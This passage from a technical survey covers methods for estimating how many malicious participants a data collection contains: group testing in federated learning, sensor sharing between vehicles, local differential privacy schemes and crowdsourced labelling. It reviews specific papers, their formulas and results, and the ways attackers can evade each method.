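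The server can use the steps to estimate the number of attackers and their strength separately. The average score over all groups gives only the product αδ, which can be the same for a few strong attackers as for many mild ones. The spacing of the steps gives δ, and the fraction of groups on each step gives α. If the server can read k for every group, it can add up the attackers. For 100 groups of ten, the standard error then falls to 0.95 points, the same as for individual tests. For 100 groups of 50, it would be 0.4 points, whereas a pass-or-fail test on groups that large usually gives no estimate.

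But the server has to identify which step corresponds to zero attackers. If half of all users are malicious, then among 100 groups of 50 users, even the group with the fewest attackers will typically contain about 16. A server that treated that group as free of attackers would underestimate α by about 32 percentage points.

The steps also have to be large enough to tell apart. If honest updates have standard deviation σ, the average of a group of g users has standard deviation σ/√g, and neighbouring steps are δ/(σ√g) of these smaller standard deviations apart. To keep the steps four standard deviations apart, attackers would have to differ from honest users by 8σ in groups of four and by 28σ in groups of 50.

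Finally, attackers must be about equally strong. The amount of virus infected people carry varies by several orders of magnitude, so a pool's reading mostly reflects the member carrying the most. Brault and colleagues conclude that the reading can't be used to count infected members. Attackers could similarly make the steps harder to distinguish by varying the strength of their updates.

### FedGT

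*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) brought group testing to federated learning with secure aggregation. The method is for training among organisations, with up to about 50 clients. In most of the experiments, the server placed 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four, so each client belonged to about two groups on average. Secure aggregation ran separately within each group, and the server saw eight sums, one per group.

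The overlap between groups helps the server identify attackers. A client that belongs to a clean group is probably honest, while one whose groups all fail is a suspect. Xhemrishi and colleagues used an error-correcting code to assign clients to groups, because finding attackers from failed groups is much like finding wrong bits from failed checks.

The server gives each group two scores. One is the performance of the group's model on 100 clean examples. The other is the first principal component of the weights in the model's last layer, which is the group's position along the direction in which the groups differ most. Xhemrishi and colleagues observed that groups with the same number of attackers tend to have similar positions, as the steps described above would suggest. The server therefore divides the groups into clusters with k-means. It tries up to five clusters, since a group of four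 can contain zero to four attackers, and chooses the number of clusters with two standard measures of how well separated they are. It then labels the best-performing cluster clean and all the others contaminated. FedGT therefore uses the steps to find the clean groups but not to count attackers.

The count depends only on z, the number of clean groups. For each possible number f of malicious clients, the server calculates the probability that f attackers, placed at random, would leave exactly z groups clean. It chooses the f that makes this probability largest:

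$$\hat f=\arg\max_f \Pr(Z=z\mid f)$$

With 15 clients and f attackers, a group of four is clean with probability $\binom{11}{f}/\binom{15}{f}$. The average number of clean groups out of eight is therefore:

| Attackers among 15 clients | Average number of clean groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 |

One attacker is easy to tell from none, but four and five attackers often leave the same number of clean groups. The calculation also does not account for test errors, so every wrong result changes z and may change the estimate.

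Xhemrishi and colleagues limit the number of attackers each design can handle to the largest number with at most a 20% chance of contaminating every group. This limit is five for the 15-client design and eight for a design with 30 clients in 12 groups of six. The server considers no higher number, so the estimated share of attackers can't exceed 33% in the smaller design or 27% in the larger one, whatever the true share. If every group contains an attacker, the clustering won't reveal it, because the server always labels the best-performing cluster clean.

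#### The cost in privacy

Overlapping groups can leak more than separate ones, because the server can combine their sums. If two groups of four share three members, subtracting one sum from the other cancels the updates of those three clients and leaves the difference between the remaining two. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT is as private as secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients that any such combination can isolate. They chose designs in which r equals the group size, so the overlaps reveal nothing extra. Each client's update is therefore hidden in a sum of four updates in the 15-client design and six in the 30-client design, instead of a sum over all clients.

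Larger groups would give clients more privacy but make attackers harder to count. With three attackers among 15 clients, an average of 36% of groups of four would contain no attackers, compared with under 8% of groups of eight.

#### Results on three datasets

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. They divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 evenly at random among the clients, but divided ISIC2019 mostly by the equipment that took the pictures, so its clients had very different data. All attackers mislabeled their data, either to cause one particular error or to lower overall accuracy. The server ran the group tests only once, in the first round for MNIST and the fifth for the other two.

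After estimating f, the server removed clients in one of two ways. It either removed exactly the f̂ most suspicious clients or removed every client whose evidence crossed a threshold, which could mean more or fewer than f̂. On CIFAR-10, attackers who labeled horses as deer caused the final model to mistake this percentage of horses for deer:

| Attackers among 15 | No defence | Removing f̂ clients | Removing by threshold | Removing exactly the attackers |
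|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 18.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

Xhemrishi and colleagues don't report how close f̂ was to f. The best available evidence is the column for removing f̂ clients, which suggests that the estimate was good for up to three attackers and then got worse. With five attackers, the error rate was about the same as with three attackers and no defence, so some of the five probably remained. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute the decline in performance to the estimate, since f gets harder to estimate as attackers contaminate more groups.

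The threshold caught more attackers but also removed more honest clients. With five attackers, the model's overall accuracy was 76.5% for the threshold, 79.5% for removing f̂ clients, and 80.5% for removing exactly the attackers.

The pattern was similar when attackers tried to lower overall accuracy. With five attackers, MNIST accuracy was 80.4% without a defence, 85.0% after removing f̂ clients and 89.6% with the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 49.1%, 71.7% and 76.8%. In the 30-client design with six attackers, the threshold version removed almost exactly the attackers.

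Honest clients with unusual data can inflate the count of attackers. On ISIC2019, 19.5% of the group tests gave the wrong result in the attack that labeled melanomas as moles, compared with 5.4% on MNIST and 9.2% on CIFAR-10. Even with no attackers, FedGT lowered the fraction of melanomas that the model mistook for moles from 25.9% to 16.1%, almost certainly by removing honest clients whose data made the model worse. A defender who read f̂ as the number of attackers would therefore have reported attackers when there were none.

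This may be partly because Xhemrishi and colleagues disabled the check for whether the groups form a single cluster for ISIC2019, which makes it hard for the server to classify all groups as clean. They kept the check for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where, with no attackers, the results were nearly the same with the defence as without it.

### Vehicles that share sensor data

Two other methods count attackers by testing groups, but they protect a trained model in use rather than the training process. Nearby vehicles exchange processed laser-scanner data so that each can detect objects outside its own view. A malicious vehicle can send altered data that make false objects appear or real ones disappear. Counting the malicious vehicles nearby is much the same problem as counting malicious users in federated training, and a vehicle can run several group tests a second.

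#### Looking for the largest clean group

*Among Us* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents ROBOSAC, a method that assumes a car can trust its own sensors. The car detects objects on its own and then again with data from s of its S neighbours, chosen at random. If the two results are similar enough, ROBOSAC classifies all s neighbours as honest, so the malicious share of the S neighbours is at most 1 − s/S.

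This is an upper bound on α, which anomaly scores alone generally can't provide. Fang and colleagues can give one because they assume that any attacker in the group visibly changes the result, so the bound fails if some attackers are too subtle to do that.

The car starts by trusting everyone. With five neighbours, it first tests all five together. If that fails, it tests random groups of four, then three, and so on. A failed group of four doesn't rule out a single attacker, because the group may have happened to include him, so the car returns to the larger sizes until it has tried each often enough. Fang and colleagues set the number of tries to

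$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\alpha)^s\right]}\right\rceil$$

where p is the desired chance of finding a clean group, 99% in their experiments.

The formula overestimates the chance of success for such small numbers. With one attacker among five neighbours, it gives a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance that a group of four is clean, so nine tries should succeed 99% of the time. But only one of the five possible groups of four leaves the attacker out, so the true chance is 20%, and nine tries succeed 87% of the time. In one of their experiments, Fang and colleagues measured 89%. Testing each of the five groups once would have taken fewer tries and been certain to include the clean group.

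The estimates were still accurate. In ten runs for each number of attackers from zero to five, the method found the right share every time except in one run with one attacker and one run with two. It needed an average of about eight tests with one attacker and 59 with four.

The approach doesn't suit large crowds. With ten attackers among 100 clients, a random group of 90 would contain no attackers about once in 17 trillion tries. A random group of ten would contain none a third of the time, but finding such a group would prove only that α is at most 90%. The pooled estimator extracts much more information from the same tests because it uses the fraction of groups that pass instead of the size of the largest passing group.

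#### Counting from the rate of clean checks

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRBI, a method that uses this fraction and doesn't require the car to trust its own sensors. PRBI compares each new set of detected objects with the set from the previous frame. In tests, the similarity between successive frames was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 under attack.

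When a frame looks suspicious, the car splits all vehicles, including itself, into two groups and tests each. If a coin toss decided whether each vehicle joined a group, the group would avoid all k attackers with probability $2^{-k}$. Writing η for the observed rate of clean checks gives

$$k\approx\log_2\frac1\eta$$

Each check covers about half of the vehicles, so if a quarter of the checks are clean, there are about two attackers. This is the pooled estimator applied to groups of that size. It quickly becomes uninformative as the number of attackers grows, because ten attackers would leave about one clean check in 1,000.

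The approximation is also poor when almost every vehicle is malicious. Yu and colleagues compare it with the exact probability for five vehicles, excluding the empty group. With four attackers, only one of the 31 possible groups is clean, and from this rate, the formula gives an estimate of 4.95 attackers.

In practice, PRBI puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other, rather than splitting them at random. The size of the suspicious group is the current estimate of k, rounded down. PRBI calculates η per vehicle, as the fraction of all vehicles' checks that were clean. The formula then serves more to correct the estimate through feedback than to calculate it directly. If the estimate is too low, some attackers remain in the second group, both groups fail, η falls and the estimate rises. If the estimate is high enough to put all attackers in the first group, the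 second group passes, η rises and the estimate falls. Yu and colleagues prove that this process settles at the true number. Their proof assumes that attackers are at the top of the list of suspects, although honest vehicles that have not yet passed a check have the same score.

With five vehicles, PRBI found all attackers within about two to four frames on average and used about 2.5 tests per frame. Its only errors in the main experiments came with two attackers, when it stopped too early and flagged 6% of honest vehicles. It takes much longer with more vehicles. At the dataset's five frames per second, 15 vehicles take about 100 frames (20 seconds) and 20 vehicles take up to 500 frames (100 seconds). Some vehicles at a busy junction would probably drive off in that time.

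### When the assumptions fail

The pooled estimator assumes that attackers are spread over the groups at random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are malicious, but all of them are in the same ten of the 100 groups, perhaps because the server groups users by region or sign-up date. The estimator then gives a malicious share of 1.0% instead of 10%. If the attackers instead arranged to have one member in each group, it would give 100%. Disease surveys have the same problem because infected people often live together. Brault and colleagues note that a pool from one household or hall of residence is likely to contain several infected people. A server can largely avoid this problem by drawing the groups at random and keeping them secret until users have sent their updates. FedGT's design allows the server to publish the groups in advance, which improves transparency but would help an attacker who can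 choose which clients to take over.

Group tests can also detect only attackers who are active during the test. If attackers behave honestly half the time, the estimate will be half as large, as with individual scores. FedGT's single test round would miss an attacker who started in the following round. Repeating the tests on the same groups helps, because an attacker who is active half the time has only a 1 in 32 chance of escaping five tests in a row. But with a false-positive rate of 5% per test, 23% of clean groups would also fail at least one of the five, and the defender would have to correct for that.

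PRBI still worked when malicious vehicles attacked only in every third or fifth frame, because it runs its checks only when something looks wrong. In those experiments, however, all malicious vehicles attacked in the same frames. If they took turns, one that was not attacking could be in a group that passed a check, and PRBI would no longer count it among the vehicles that have never passed.

The assumption that one attacker makes a whole group fail the test is the hardest to guarantee. Averaging g updates shrinks an attacker's deviation by a factor of g but honest variation by only √g. In a group of ten, an attacker five standard deviations from the honest average therefore shifts the group's average by 1.6 standard deviations of that average. A test that flags 5% of clean groups would flag 47% of groups with one such attacker and 94% of groups with two. If the true malicious share α were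 10%, about 55% of groups would pass, and the uncorrected formula would give an estimate of 5.8%.

Medical researchers have studied the same effect. *A methodology for deriving the sensitivity of pooled testing* reports simulations in which a design that ignored dilution gave badly biased estimates of prevalence. *Pooled Testing for Effective Estimation of the Prevalence of Schistosoma mansoni* derives an estimator for a parasite test that becomes less sensitive as more people share a slide. Brault and colleagues divide their estimate by the probability that a pool with one infected member tests positive, which they calculate from hospital data on how much virus patients carry. A defender has no such data on attackers, who can choose how strong to make their attacks.

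Dilution also limits the attackers, because the model averages their updates with everyone else's. In FedGT's experiments, four attackers among 15 clients made the undefended CIFAR-10 model mistake 26% of horses for deer. One attacker in a group of four supplies about the same proportion of the updates. In any group smaller than 1/α, a single attacker makes up a larger share than attackers do of the whole crowd. An attack that noticeably lowers the whole model's accuracy should therefore lower the group model's accuracy at least as much, although a test on only 100 clean examples may be too noisy to show it. This argument doesn't cover backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean examples almost unchanged and which FedGT's experiments did not include.

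## Experiments that vary how users report

A collector who sets the rules for reporting can make honest behaviour predictable. Suppose 10,000 users each send a number between −1 and 1, and the rules make honest users add so much random noise that their reports spread evenly over the range. The collector receives 3,750 reports in the left half and 6,250 in the right half. If attackers report only in the right half, all 3,750 reports on the left are honest. About as many honest reports must lie on the right, so there are about 7,500 honest users and 2,500 attackers. This puts α at 25%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

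This is Storey's formula with a cut-off of 0.5, but here the collector can learn the honest distribution without trusted users, because the reporting rules determine it.

### Noise with a known distribution

Companies already have users' devices add noise, though to protect privacy rather than to count attackers. In *local differential privacy*, each device randomises its report before sending it, so the collector never sees the true value. Chrome and iOS both use such schemes, according to Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Aggregation against General Colluding Attackers*. The formal requirement is that for any two true values x and x′ and any report y,

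$$P(y\mid x)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(y\mid x')$$

The number ε is the *privacy budget*. At ε = 0, a report would have the same distribution whatever the true value, and honest reports get closer to this as ε shrinks.

Surveys on sensitive topics use the same idea. *Estimating the prevalence of sensitive behaviour and cheating with a dual design* describes a survey in which respondents secretly throw two dice. They answer "yes" if the sum is 2, 3 or 4, "no" if it is 11 or 12, and truthfully otherwise. The dice therefore force a "yes" one time in six and a "no" one time in twelve. If everybody follows the rules, between 17% and 92% of the answers will be "yes", whatever the true answers are. If only 10% are "yes", at least 40% of respondents must have ignored the dice.

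Du and colleagues mostly use a scheme for numbers called the piecewise mechanism. A user with a true value v between −1 and 1 sends a number between −C and C, where

$$C=\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}+1}{e^{\varepsilon/2}-1}$$

With probability $e^{\varepsilon/2}/(e^{\varepsilon/2}+1)$, the device draws this number from an interval of width C − 1 whose position depends on v. Otherwise it draws from the rest of the range. The average of all honest reports is an unbiased estimate of the average true value.

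At ε = 2, the interval covers 27% of the range and contains 73% of the reports, so the distribution of honest reports depends heavily on users' true values, which the collector doesn't know. At ε = 1/16, the interval covers 49% of the range and contains 51% of the reports, so honest reports are almost evenly spread whatever the true values are.

This is why a smaller budget gives a sharper estimate of α. Suppose there are no attackers and every user has a true value of 1, which pushes honest reports to the right. Counting the left half, as in the opening example, would then give a false malicious share of $1-e^{-\varepsilon/2}$:

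| Privacy budget ε | Largest possible report C | False malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 63% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 39% |
| 1/2 | 8.0 | 22% |
| 1/4 | 16 | 12% |
| 1/16 | 64 | 3% |

The middle column shows the drawback. Attackers can skip the noise and send C itself. If honest values average zero and 25% of users are attackers who do this, the estimated mean will be about 1.0 at ε = 1 and 16 at ε = 1/16, although no true value exceeds 1. Each attacker can therefore do the most harm at the same budgets that make attackers easiest to count. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019) describes a general trade-off of this kind, in which stronger privacy makes the schemes it studies less secure.

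### Fitting honest and false reports together

Du and colleagues' *expectation-maximisation filter* improves on counting halves by reconstructing the honest users' true values at the same time as the false reports. It divides both the true values and the reports into buckets. Let $x_k$ be the fraction of all users who are honest and have a true value in bucket k, and let $y_i$ be the fraction who are attackers reporting in bucket i. The filter chooses the fractions that maximise the log-likelihood

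$$\ell(x,y)=\sum_i c_i\,\ln\Bigl(\sum_k M_{ik}\,x_k+y_i\Bigr)$$

subject to all the fractions adding up to 1. Here $c_i$ is the number of reports in bucket i, and $M_{ik}$ is the probability that the noise turns an honest value in bucket k into a report in bucket i. The collector can calculate every $M_{ik}$ from the reporting rules. The estimated malicious share is the sum of the $y_i$.

The filter finds the maximum likelihood iteratively. It starts with equal fractions and divides the reports in each bucket between honest users and attackers in the proportions those fractions predict. It then calculates new fractions from the totals and repeats the process until the likelihood stops improving.

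The filter still needs some restriction on the attackers. If it allowed false reports in every bucket, it could set each $y_i$ to the observed fraction of reports and fit the data perfectly. Du and colleagues prove that it would then classify all users as malicious, an extreme case of the non-identifiability described in the mathematical results. They therefore allow false reports on only one side of a dividing point, usually zero, and assume that fewer than half of the users are malicious.

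To find which side the false reports are on, they run the filter twice, allowing false reports first on the left and then on the right, and choose the run that gives the flatter histogram of honest values. When the noise is strong, honest reports contain little information about true values, so the run on the correct side leaves the honest histogram nearly as flat as it started. The run on the wrong side has to treat the false reports as honest, which creates a large peak. In 20 comparisons on taxi data, with four kinds of false reports and five budgets, the correct side always had the lower variance. The wrong side's variance was between about three and more than 70 times as high.

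Du and colleagues justify the one-sided model by proving that any attack on the mean has a one-sided equivalent that shifts the mean by the same amount. This is good enough for correcting the mean, but the equivalent attack can involve fewer attackers. If 1,000 attackers report C and another 1,000 report −C, their effects on the mean cancel, and the equivalent one-sided attack has no attackers. In the opening example, if 1,000 of the 2,500 attackers had reported on the left, the collector would have received 4,750 reports on the left and 5,250 on the right, and would have estimated α at 5% instead of 25%.

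### Random groups with different budgets

In a first version of the method, every user reports twice. The collector uses the report with the smaller budget to measure the attackers and the one with the larger budget to calculate the mean. Attackers who know the rules can easily beat this by behaving honestly in the first report and lying in the second.

The *Differential Aggregation Protocol* removes the separate measurement. The collector divides users at random into equal groups, each with its own budget. With a total budget of 1 and a minimum of 1/16, the five groups have budgets of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Users with smaller budgets report repeatedly until they have used the same total, so those in the last group send 16 reports each. The collector runs the filter in every group, subtracts the estimated false reports and calculates a mean. It then combines the five means, giving more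 weight to the more precise ones.

Every report now counts toward both the estimate of α and the final mean, so attackers who behave well in any group give up their influence on that group's mean. Random assignment also makes α about the same in all groups, so the collector can take the estimate from a group with a small budget, where it is most accurate, and apply it to the others. Du and colleagues find that this usually improves the mean.

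Users know their own budgets, which weakens this protection. With a total budget of 1, the published formula gives the group with the smallest budget only about 0.3% of the weight in the final mean. Attackers assigned to that group could behave honestly, giving up almost no influence over the mean, and spoil the best measurement of α. The collector might notice that estimates from the other groups were higher, but those estimates tend to be too high anyway.

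Survey researchers use random groups to estimate how many people break the rules. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* applied this method to doping among recreational triathletes. A neutral question about somebody's birthday determined whether each athlete got the doping question or an instruction to answer "yes". The chance of getting the doping question was 25% for half of the athletes and 75% for the other half.

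The model assumes that cheaters always answer "no". Let π be the share of rule-following athletes who dope, b the share of rule-following athletes who don't, and c the share of cheaters. The expected fractions of "yes" answers in the two groups are then

$$\lambda_1=\pi+0.75\,b,\qquad \lambda_2=\pi+0.25\,b$$

For example, if 70% of the first group and 30% of the second answer "yes", then b is 80%, π is 10%, and the remaining 10% are cheaters. One group alone would not be enough to separate the three shares. The estimate works without extreme noise because the model specifies how cheaters behave. A collector facing adaptive attackers can't safely make that assumption.

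People who break the rules may also not be malicious. *New non-randomised model to assess the prevalence of discriminating behaviour* cites a study of whether patients take their medication, in which almost half of the respondents didn't follow the questionnaire's instructions. Software that adds the noise automatically should produce fewer accidental violations, but users of a faulty app could still look like a group of attackers.

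### Tests on synthetic and real data

Du and colleagues tested the filter on four datasets. Two were synthetic, with a million skewed values each. The third contained about a million New York taxi pick-up times from January 2018. The fourth, from a retirement dataset, contained about 607,000 records of San Francisco city employees' pay and benefits since fiscal year 2013. The researchers rescaled all values to between −1 and 1 and by default made 25% of users malicious.

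For large privacy budgets, the estimated share was far from the true share. The error shrank toward zero as the budget fell, for every dataset and range of false reports tested. The same happened when another noise scheme replaced the piecewise mechanism.

With no attackers, the filter still estimated a malicious share of 2% to 4% at ε = 1/16. Chance explains part of this. The estimated number of attackers in a bucket can't be negative, so the filter counts some random surpluses as attackers without subtracting the shortfalls in other buckets. For a million evenly distributed reports in 1,000 buckets, this effect alone would produce an estimate of about 0.9%. With 10,000 reports in 100 buckets, it would produce nearly 3%. A collector who gets an estimate of 3% therefore can't conclude that there are any attackers.

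#### Attackers who follow the rules

Attackers can also pretend to have a true value of 1 and then add noise as the rules require. The filter's estimate of the share of such attackers was 3% to 4%, which the collector can't distinguish from the result for a clean crowd. More data or smaller budgets would not help, because these attackers' reports have the same distribution as those of honest users whose true value is 1.

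However, attackers who add the noise as instructed do less damage. If honest values average zero and 25% of users falsely claim a value of 1, the estimated mean rises to 0.25 at any privacy budget. If those users skipped the noise, they could raise it to 1.0 at ε = 1, as calculated above. The filter therefore counts attackers who exploit the noise but misses those who only lie about their values, so its estimate is closer to a measure of one kind of attack than to α.

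Du and colleagues treat a small estimate as a possible sign of such evasion and switch to a defence that compares many random subsets of users. This defence reduced the error in the mean but didn't reveal how many attackers there were.

#### Attackers on both sides

In another test, 25% of users were malicious, and some of them acted as decoys, reporting on the opposite side from the other attackers to mislead the filter. The budget was 1/2. Most attackers sent values spread evenly between C/2 and C, while the decoys sent −C/2. The error in the mean stayed low until decoys made up about 20% to 30% of the attackers, then jumped because the filter started to choose the wrong side. The error fell again with more decoys.

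The error falls because decoys pull the mean away from where the attackers want it. If a quarter of the attackers are decoys, the attackers' combined pull on the mean is about 42% weaker than if they had all reported on the right.

Decoys distort the estimated share of attackers before they distort the estimated mean. In the limit where honest reports are evenly spread, a fraction a of attackers acting as decoys reduces the estimated share from α to α(1 − 2a). Each decoy on the left leads the collector to infer one more honest user on the right, so it lowers the estimated number of attackers by two. With 25% attackers, of whom 20% are decoys, the estimate would be 15%, even if the collector chose the correct side.

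Identifying the correct side and roughly the correct share of attackers does not guarantee a more accurate mean. On the taxi data and one synthetic dataset, the basic filter sometimes did worse than ignoring the attackers. This happened at large budgets when the false reports lay close to the true mean, because the filter removed too many honest reports.

### Detecting individual fake users

Known noise can also help a collector identify attackers one by one. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Diffstats, a method for schemes that estimate how popular each item on a list is. In one such scheme, a user starts with a row that has one position per item and contains a single 1, with zeros elsewhere. The user then adds noise and reports the result. The noise keeps the 1 half the time and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability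 1/(e^ε + 1).

With 1,024 items and ε = 1, an honest report contains about 275 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 14. In the standard attack, fake users put ones at the items they want to promote, then add others at random until the total is 275. Each fake report has a typical total, but as a group they stand out because only about 2.8% of honest reports contain exactly 275 ones. If 5% of users are attackers, 7.7% of all reports will have that total. The lower bound from the mathematical results is then (0.077 − 0.028)/(1 − 0.028), or 5%, which equals the true share here because every attacker's report contains exactly 275 ones.

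Diffstats uses the spike to identify users rather than to estimate α. It looks for totals that are too common and for groups of users who all report ones for the same popular items. It then flags the group whose removal leaves the totals that best fit the honest distribution. The method doesn't need an estimate of α in advance or a score threshold, but the defender has to choose how many popular items to examine (Li and colleagues used six).

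In most tests of the standard attack, Diffstats achieved an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 for an earlier detector. (The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the fraction of flagged users who are malicious.) Dividing the number of flagged users by the total would give an estimate of α, but a detector with an F1 score of 0.8 could flag anywhere from two-thirds to one and a half times the true number of attackers. If the true share were 5%, the estimate could be as low as 3.3% or as high as 7.5%.

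Attackers can also remove the spike by varying their number of ones in the same way as honest users do. Against this attack, Diffstats had an F1 score of zero on all three datasets, with 1% to 10% of users malicious. Li and colleagues therefore add a test that sums the estimated counts of all items that are clearly more popular than noise could explain, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds the number of users. At ε = 1/2, the test was right every time when at least 5% of users were malicious. At 1%, its accuracy ranged from 98% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The test detects attacks but does not estimate α.

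*LDPGuard* (2024) estimates the percentage of fake users, then applies a defence designed for the particular attack. Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs two rounds of reports, which they think may be impractical.

#### Scores for ratings and other key-value data

*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Key-Value Data* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studies reports that pair an item with a number, such as a film and its rating. In one scheme, users report in ten rounds. Each round, an honest user's device picks an item at random from the whole list, while an attacker keeps picking the items he wants to promote. A user's anomaly score is the largest number of rounds in which they reported on the same item. The collector flags anyone whose score reaches a threshold, which is set by hand and is two by default.

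Wu and colleagues don't use these scores to estimate α, but their scheme makes this fairly easy. Because honest devices pick items at random, the collector can calculate the false-positive rate instead of measuring it. With 320 items, as in their mobile-app dataset, about 13% of honest users would pick some item twice within ten rounds. If 17.5% of all users reached that threshold, the lower bound on α would be about 5%. Without correcting for false positives, the collector would count many honest users as attackers.

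The defence worked when few users were malicious and they promoted few items. When 5% of users were malicious, it was ineffective regardless of how many items they promoted. An attacker with at least ten items to promote could also pick a new one in every round.

Their other detector is an isolation forest, which finds unusual users by repeatedly splitting the data at random. It divides users into two groups, and the collector treats the group with more known honest users as honest. This requires a trusted sample but no hand-set score threshold. The detector flagged as many as 22% of honest users in one scheme and missed many fake users when they were a small share of the total, so the size of its suspicious group is a poor estimate of α.

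### Reports without added noise

Ordinary ratings and model updates contain no noise with a known distribution, so a collector can't calculate the filter's probabilities $M_{ik}$. The collector would have to estimate the honest distribution from trusted users, which would introduce the errors described in the mathematical results.

Some federated systems add noise to protect privacy. In *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (2023), the noise is much larger than the client's actual update, and the server rejects any upload that doesn't fit this pattern. If the noise is Gaussian and the model has a million parameters, the length of a pure-noise upload varies by only about 0.07%, so the server can detect uploads that are much longer or shorter. But an attacker who adds the correct noise to a small false update passes the test. The design limits the damage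 such attackers can do, but it doesn't estimate how many there are.

Random assignment is useful even without noise. A site that randomly chooses which items each user rates can calculate how often honest users should encounter the same item, so accounts that rate one item too often are evidence of manipulation, much like the repeated items in Wu and colleagues' scheme. Honest users who skip items they don't care about would complicate the calculation.

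To reveal attackers, the random change has to affect them differently from honest users. If a site shows two chatbot answers in random order, it can detect bots that always choose the left one. But an attacker promoting a particular model will choose it on either side, as would an honest user who prefers its answers. Counting repeated votes for that model could catch an attacker who used one account. In the earlier simulation of Chatbot Arena, though, the attacker needed only 696 votes, which 696 accounts could cast with one vote each.

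## Studies of crowd workers, voters and human feedback

A collector can test workers by slipping in questions whose answers are already known. Suppose honest workers get 90% of these questions right, but the whole pool gets only 83%. If honest workers are right with probability h, attackers with probability m, and the pool with probability c, the Rogan–Gladen correction, with wrong answers as the flags, becomes

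$$\alpha=\frac{h-c}{h-m}$$

If attackers are right 20% of the time, the malicious share α is 0.07/0.70, or 10%. It is 7.8% if they are always wrong and 17.5% if they guess between two possible answers. The same test results therefore fit shares that differ by more than a factor of two, and the collector has to assume how attackers behave to choose among them.

The lowest figure, 7.8%, is the usual lower bound, which assumes attackers answer every question wrong. It would fall to 5.7% if honest workers were really right 88% of the time.

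Asking each worker several questions lets the collector see how scores are distributed across workers. On 20 questions, honest workers average 18 right answers, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Attackers who are right 20% of the time average 4, and guessers average 10. Either kind would form a group separate from the honest workers, and the collector could estimate α from the group's size and m from its average score.

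But this only works if honest workers are about equally accurate. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) lists workers' error rates in 14 public datasets. In the "Surprise" dataset, 38 workers chose between two labels and were wrong 51% of the time on average, with individual error rates from 0% to 85%. If honest workers' accuracy, h, were 90%, the formula would give a malicious share of 46% if attackers were always wrong, and more than 100% if they guessed. More likely, the task was hard or ambiguous and honest workers were much less than 90% accurate.

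Attackers could also pass the test if it is given only at the start. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes workers who label the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) cites work showing that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for harmless reasons. It also notes that researchers define "spammer" in different ways, some by intention and others by random answers.

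### Learning error rates from agreement

Without known answers, a collector can still learn how accurate workers are from how often they agree. Take three workers who choose between two answers and make mistakes independently. If worker i is right with probability $p_i$, and workers i and j agree on a fraction $a_{ij}$ of tasks, then

$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

Three workers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. The solution for the first worker is

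$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

If the first two workers agree on 82% of tasks and each agrees with the third on 74%, the first two are each right 90% of the time and the third 80%. If each agreed with the third on only 26%, the third would be right 20% of the time.

The equations have a second solution, in which every accuracy p becomes 1 − p. For example, three workers who are right 90%, 90% and 80% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as three who are right 10%, 10% and 20% of the time. To choose between the two solutions, the collector has to assume that workers are mostly right, which is the honest-majority assumption again.

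The standard method for larger crowds is a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) describes the version for yes-or-no tasks. Each worker j has two accuracies: $s_j$, the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is yes, and $t_j$, the probability of answering "no" when the truth is no. The program first treats the fraction of workers who said "yes" to an item as the probability that the truth is yes. It then estimates every worker's accuracies from these probabilities, recalculates the probabilities from the accuracies, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

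The second step gives more weight to better workers. Suppose "yes" and "no" items are equally common, and a worker who is right 90% of the time says "yes" while two who are right 60% of the time say "no". These answers have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the correct answer is "yes" and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is "no", so the odds are 4 to 1 for "yes" even though most of the workers said "no".

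Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if workers err independently. Coordinated attackers don't, which can severely distort the estimates. Suppose two colluders always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, and an honest worker is right 90% of the time. The colluders agree with each other on 100% of tasks and with the honest worker on 58%. The three-worker formula then estimates the colluders' accuracy at 100% and the honest worker's at 58%, because it cannot account for workers who agree for reasons other than being right.

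### Spammers and saboteurs

Raykar and Yu use the two accuracies to define a spammer score:

$$S_j=(s_j+t_j-1)^2$$

A spammer here is a worker whose answers don't depend on the truth, so $s_j + t_j = 1$ and the score is zero. A perfect worker scores 1. The score is better than accuracy at finding workers who don't look at the items. If 95% of items are "no", a worker who always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but scores zero.

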